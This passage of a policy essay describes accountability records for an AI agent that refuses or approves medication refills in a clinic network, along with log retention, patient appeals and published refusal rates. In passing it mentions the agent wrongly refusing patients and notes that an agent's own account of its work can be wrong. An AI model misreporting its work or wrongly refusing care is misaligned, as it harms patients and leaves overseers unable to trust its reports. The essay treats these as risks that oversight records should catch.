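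- *The instructions in force.* The network should keep every version with its dates, the name of the person who approved it and the reason for each change. It should also record which version of the agent's model was running.
- *The evidence used.* The record should list the documents and test results that the agent opened, and those that were missing, unreadable or unopened. For the patient with the stomach bleed, this would show whether the hospital's letter had arrived.
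- *The escalations.* The record should show which conditions for escalation the software checked, whether any applied, when the case reached a person and how long it waited.
- *The reviewer's actions.* If a person reviewed the case, the record should show what information they had, what they decided and why, and whether they had the power to choose differently.

Software outside the model should create as many of these records as possible, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. The records also protect the pharmacist. They could show that the letter never arrived, or that the pharmacist had asked for access to the hospital inbox and a manager had refused.

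Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. If a patient had a stroke eight months after a wrong refusal, the network could already have lawfully deleted the evidence, unless another law on medical records required it to keep the logs longer. It would be safer to keep the record of each decision as long as the patient's other medical records.

Baum and colleagues point out that records do not help people who have no recognised right to object or lack the resources to do so. In Michigan, many claimants never saw the questionnaire that led to a finding of fraud. A refused patient should get a plain-language message that gives the reason and names someone who can reverse the decision. The appeal must also be quick. Where it is safe, the clinic could supply a few days' medicine while a pharmacist reviews the case.

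Individual appeals will still miss drift. A rural patient who appealed a refusal based on an overdue blood test would learn only that the agent had applied the rule correctly. To let patients challenge the rule itself, the network would have to publish refusal rates by clinic and give a patient group or local doctor the right to demand an explanation.
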